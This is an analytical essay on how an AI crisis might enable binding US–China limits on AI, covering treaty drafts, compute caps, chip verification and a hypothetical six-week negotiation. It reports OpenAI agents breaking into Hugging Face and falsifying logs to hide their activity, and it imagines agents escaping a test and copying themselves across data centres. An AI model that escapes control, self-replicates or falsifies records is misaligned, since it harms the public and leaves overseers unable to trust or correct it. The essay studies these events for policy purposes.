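The incidents of summer 2026 did not lead the United States and China to accept binding limits on AI, but a worse incident might. In a paper published on 30 March 2026 by Chatham House, a London policy institute, Wilkinson and colleagues say that rapid progress towards such limits may be possible only after a crisis. They set out what governments and companies should prepare beforehand.

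One explanation for the present deadlock over an AI treaty focuses largely on what each side would lose. The US government can already regulate American companies at home, so it has no reason to accept a treaty that constrains them. The Chinese government will not let outsiders examine confidential models or the way Chinese companies train them. Many smaller countries depend on one of the two for technology and do not want to lose access. A crisis could make doing nothing worse for governments than agreeing, and it could let a few leaders act before the usual opponents organise.

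Governments can take small steps without a crisis, since the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the talks are not binding, and the paper's argument is mainly about binding rules.

### Lessons from three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the Covid-19 pandemic. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act quickly. Governments then adopted stricter capital rules for banks, called Basel III, and replaced an existing forum of regulators with the stronger Financial Stability Board. The pandemic killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet it produced few lasting international institutions. Governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, many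 people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not compel anyone to cooperate.

Their other case is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Britain then centralised more of its response to cyberattacks. Much less happened internationally, which they attribute to the lack of any organisation responsible for handling such attacks. They say WannaCry helped clarify what states must not do in cyberspace, but according to one of their own notes, the UN's norms on this date from 2015, two years before the attack.

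The comparison is more useful than a list of successes because it includes a failure. But the financial crisis and the pandemic differed in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference mattered. The WHO was also much older than the Financial Stability Board and had binding rules on reporting outbreaks. Having an institution ready is evidently not enough if its members have given it little power.

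Wilkinson and colleagues expect lasting agreement mainly when a crisis has a clear cause, harms all the major powers about equally, and happens in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. This is discouraging for AI, because an AI incident would probably start at a company in one country, and another government could blame that country. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so they might not agree on what an incident meant.

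### What Chatham House would prepare

The paper's most ambitious proposal is to draft treaties that governments can adopt quickly. Negotiators would settle each treaty's scope and main duties in advance and write the rest as separate modules, so that leaders could choose the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the treaties where possible. Governments could help draft a treaty without promising to sign it, which should make the early talks easier.

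Wilkinson and colleagues' example is the agreement governments reached in Kigali in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years. But no disaster preceded the agreement, and Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed in 2013 to work towards such a deal. The case shows that a draft can be kept ready until politics changes, but it is weak evidence that a crisis will change the politics.

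The paper also recommends agreeing on "red lines", such as an AI system helping someone design a biological weapon, and on what governments will do when someone crosses one. It makes sense to settle this beforehand because a government whose own company has crossed a line will be tempted to dispute where the line was. Several countries have institutes that test advanced models, and Wilkinson and colleagues want these institutes to have formal duties in an emergency. Governments could also pass laws that let officials demand data or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court review.

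They also want private channels between governments. The obvious test is the channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo described what it still needs. Each government would first have to require its own major companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Without the first step, an official in Washington might be unable to warn Beijing about an incident because the company involved had not reported it.

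### Draft agreements, and what they assume

Several groups have already drafted AI treaties. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They noted that few others had tried to write a concrete text.

Two years later, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed draft. The institute, a California non-profit, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and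 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because a limit on computing power would otherwise achieve less each year. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each would also use its own intelligence services to check compliance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want this agreement. They therefore describe stages that begin with modest steps to build trust, and say leaders will need measures ready when they decide to act.

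Checking compliance is possible in principle because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would have to find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory and verify what their owners use them for. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need regular physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the monitoring.

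Nobody could build this system during a crisis. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that ordinary computer security does not prepare engineers for the problem, because a government could order its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies to work together to deceive the inspectors. They found that most of the specific research problems had received little or no work by early 2025. They suggest running pilot projects first, then having first-rate experts try to defeat the devices, and only then manufacturing them. These steps take time even with unlimited money, because each depends on the one before. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same reason for starting before a catastrophe.

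The table separates what negotiators could produce in six weeks from what they would already need to have. The middle column is a rough judgement.

| Part of an agreement | Possible in six weeks? | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the main duties | Yes, if leaders want it | Little, though a shared draft saves time |
| Duty to report incidents | Partly | National rules that make companies report, and staff who can assess the reports |
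| List of large data centres | Only roughly | Records of who bought chips and where they went |
| Inspections | A few visits | Inspectors whom both sides accept, and ways to protect secrets |
| Monitoring devices on chips | No | Tested designs, factories and time to install them |

The parts at the top are the easiest and least necessary to prepare, since experts could probably draft an AI treaty as fast as others drafted the atomic plan of 1946. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a better use of the time before a crisis. It recommends that one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories develop ways to monitor chips and adapt older methods, such as on-site inspections and remote sensing.

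### A six-week negotiation

Suppose that in 2028 AI agents made by an American company escape from a test and copy themselves to data centres in several countries. For four days they disrupt hospitals and payment systems in the United States and China, and patients die. The two presidents give their negotiators six weeks to reach an agreement. Researchers have already prepared a draft with three modules: a duty to report incidents, a two-year limit on the size of new training runs, and inspections of large data centres. These conditions favour the draft, because both countries suffer and both leaders want to negotiate.

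In the first week the negotiators need to know what happened, and most of the evidence belongs to the company. Its lawyers will worry about lawsuits, and some of its records may be false. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Chinese officials may suspect that the escape was an attack. American officials may classify the details, because an agent that can break into foreign hospitals is also a weapon. If Beijing never sees convincing evidence that the escape was an accident, the talks could end at this stage.

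Leaders might also conclude they need to move faster. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An official who already believes this could treat a terrible accident as proof of what a rival might soon be able to do.

Even if the talks continue, the incident may have made the wrong institution easier to change. The public will want to know why a company could test dangerous agents on a network connected to hospitals. The obvious remedies are stricter rules for testing, better security at data centres and compensation for victims. A limit on new training runs addresses a different danger, since the agents came from an existing model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a system that can do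 catastrophic harm, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train next, which requires more invasive checks. Their draft suits the months before such an incident better than the weeks after it.

By the second week, the negotiators are looking for draft texts. Someone near each president has to know that the modules exist and trust the people who wrote them. A draft by an American non-profit would probably get a poor reception in Beijing unless Chinese experts had worked on it too. Such collaboration is achievable, because scientists from both countries have been meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. But the scientists who attend conferences may not be the people the leadership calls in an emergency.

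The prepared text will also have competitors, and as at Bretton Woods, a competitor with its own finished document can cancel the advantage of being ready. American companies and members of Congress have written plans built around outside audits. The FRONTIER Act starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while the American draft would leave the main decisions to two governments.

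The bargaining in the third, fourth and fifth weeks depends on who would gain from an agreement. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate used in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Chinese officials could see a limit on training as a way to preserve the American lead, while American officials could fear it would give China time to catch up in secret. Inspections would ease that fear, but they require outside access that Wilkinson and colleagues think Beijing cannot accept. Reporting incidents would require much smaller concessions from both sides.

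Each government also needs support at home. In the United States, a formal treaty requires two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. The president could sign an executive agreement instead, but his successor could drop it. The text's natural supporters are people who already fear superintelligence, and they cannot supply 67 votes. The other senators needed might be worried about hospitals or Chinese hackers, and might insist on a version its drafters dislike. The companies could help if they wanted their competitors held to the same limits.

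The most likely success at the end of the sixth week is probably an agreement to report serious incidents, a short pause in the largest training runs and a committee to discuss inspections. Preparation would have mattered, because the reporting module was ready and easy to accept. But the government that adopted it would still have left out the parts its drafters thought most important, much as the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents left nuclear weapons out of the duty to report.

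Even this much may not last. The reporting offices would be awkward to close, as a working incident channel would be, but the pause would be much less stable. Drivers on Arthur's island keep to one side of the road because anyone who switches gets hurt. A company that secretly keeps training large models, however, gains more once every other company has stopped. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as more companies comply, and a limit on training cannot last without inspections that make cheating dangerous or unprofitable. Six weeks is too short to set up those inspections, so the pause could easily fail before the committee finishes its work.

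### What differs with AI

Private companies own most of what the governments would be negotiating about. In 1946 the American government controlled the bomb and could decide by itself what to offer. An American president today would have to promise that several competing companies will stop, report or open their data centres, and would depend on the same companies for advice about what the systems can do. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore ask companies to set up emergency contacts with governments and build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, though they admit that competition makes joint commitments among companies unlikely at present.

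This concentration of decisions also has an advantage. A few executives can halt training within a day without a treaty, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with part of their training in 2026. A pause could give governments time to negotiate. But American executives cannot stop a Chinese competitor, and investors will press them to resume if the talks go slowly.

The speed of technical change is a further problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations that seemed strict in 2026 would by early 2031 allow models as capable as those that needed 10²⁶ operations when the limit was set. The limit would have weakened without anyone repealing or breaking it, which Mahoney and Thelen would call drift.

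Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design used in today's language models alone saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress. A discovery of that size could make the limit obsolete before either government had finished writing regulations to enforce it. The draft bans efficiency research to prevent this, but a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

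Scholars of critical junctures have mostly studied institutions that dealt with things that change more slowly than AI. A constitution or an electoral law can take decades to gather defenders because its subject stays much the same. An AI rule may have only a few years to do so, and its technical content needs regular changes during that time. Its early defenders may end up defending a number in it that has become meaningless.

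### A bad agreement that lasts, or a good one that does not

Negotiators who write an AI agreement in a crisis will probably make serious mistakes. They could set a limit that forbids useful medical research, or one that fails to cover the dangerous systems. If the agreement is hard to change, the countries and offices that benefit from a mistake can protect it for decades. But if it is easy to leave, a government can withdraw as soon as the fear has passed.

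Some features of the draft by Scher and colleagues could become entrenched in this way. Its council would begin with two members, and challenge inspections, which let officials visit a suspected site at short notice, would need their consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. The council is small so that fewer governments have to agree to change the rules, and the draft relies on each country's own intelligence work to catch violations. But a veto granted at the founding would be very difficult to remove later, as the veto held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council has been.

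Finke studies how such an agreement should end. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined specifies exactly what would make the whole treaty unnecessary. He recommends that an AI agreement last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. Any member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead.

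This plan usefully postpones the hardest technical question until after the crisis. But as Finke recognises for fixed limits, companies that expect an agreement to expire can spend its last year preparing to train something much larger. A four-month exit creates a similar problem, because a government that simply wants to race can use it as easily as one that faces a real threat. The new organisation might also become attached to the limits that justify its existence, although people who want to profit from AI would press it to loosen them.

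If governments write an agreement in six weeks, keeping a poor limit too long seems more dangerous than losing a good one, at least where the mistake concerns numbers and definitions. Governments should therefore let the limits expire or revise them often. The capacity to check the limits deserves more protection, because trained inspectors, records of where chips are and rules that make companies report incidents would be useful under almost any later agreement, including a stricter one. If these remained after the limits lapsed, the next negotiators would have much less to improvise.

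Someone who shares Scher and colleagues' estimate of the danger could reasonably take the opposite view. If a lapse could lead to human extinction, a limit that nobody can easily remove might be worth decades of lost medical benefits. The disagreement is mostly about the probability of catastrophe, which a theory of institutions cannot determine.

### Does planning for a crisis discourage action now?

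Critics can object that this approach gives governments an excuse to delay. If experts tell a minister that serious rules are impossible until something terrible happens, she may stop trying to pass them. The crisis might never come in a useful form, or it might be so severe that no agreement could repair the damage. Scher and colleagues also oppose waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and because each year of delay spreads more chips to more places, making them harder to find and monitor.

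Wilkinson and colleagues reply that their approach is "explicitly second-best". They would prefer governments to agree in advance but do not expect it, and they think an unprepared response would be worse. Almost everything on their list is work that governments and companies would have to do now, so they are not recommending inaction.

The reply is convincing for some of that work and less so for the rest. Rules that make companies report incidents, better testing and research on verification would all help next year whether or not there is a crisis. The American and Chinese governments could begin by exchanging methods for testing models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which Bessent said he expected such an exchange. A finished treaty kept for a crisis is more vulnerable to the objection, because writing it can feel like progress while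 nothing changes. Its drafters could reduce that risk by asking governments to adopt the least demanding module immediately. If governments refuse even to require reports of serious accidents, the drafters will have learned something about the obstacles before a crisis, while there is still time to look for other allies.
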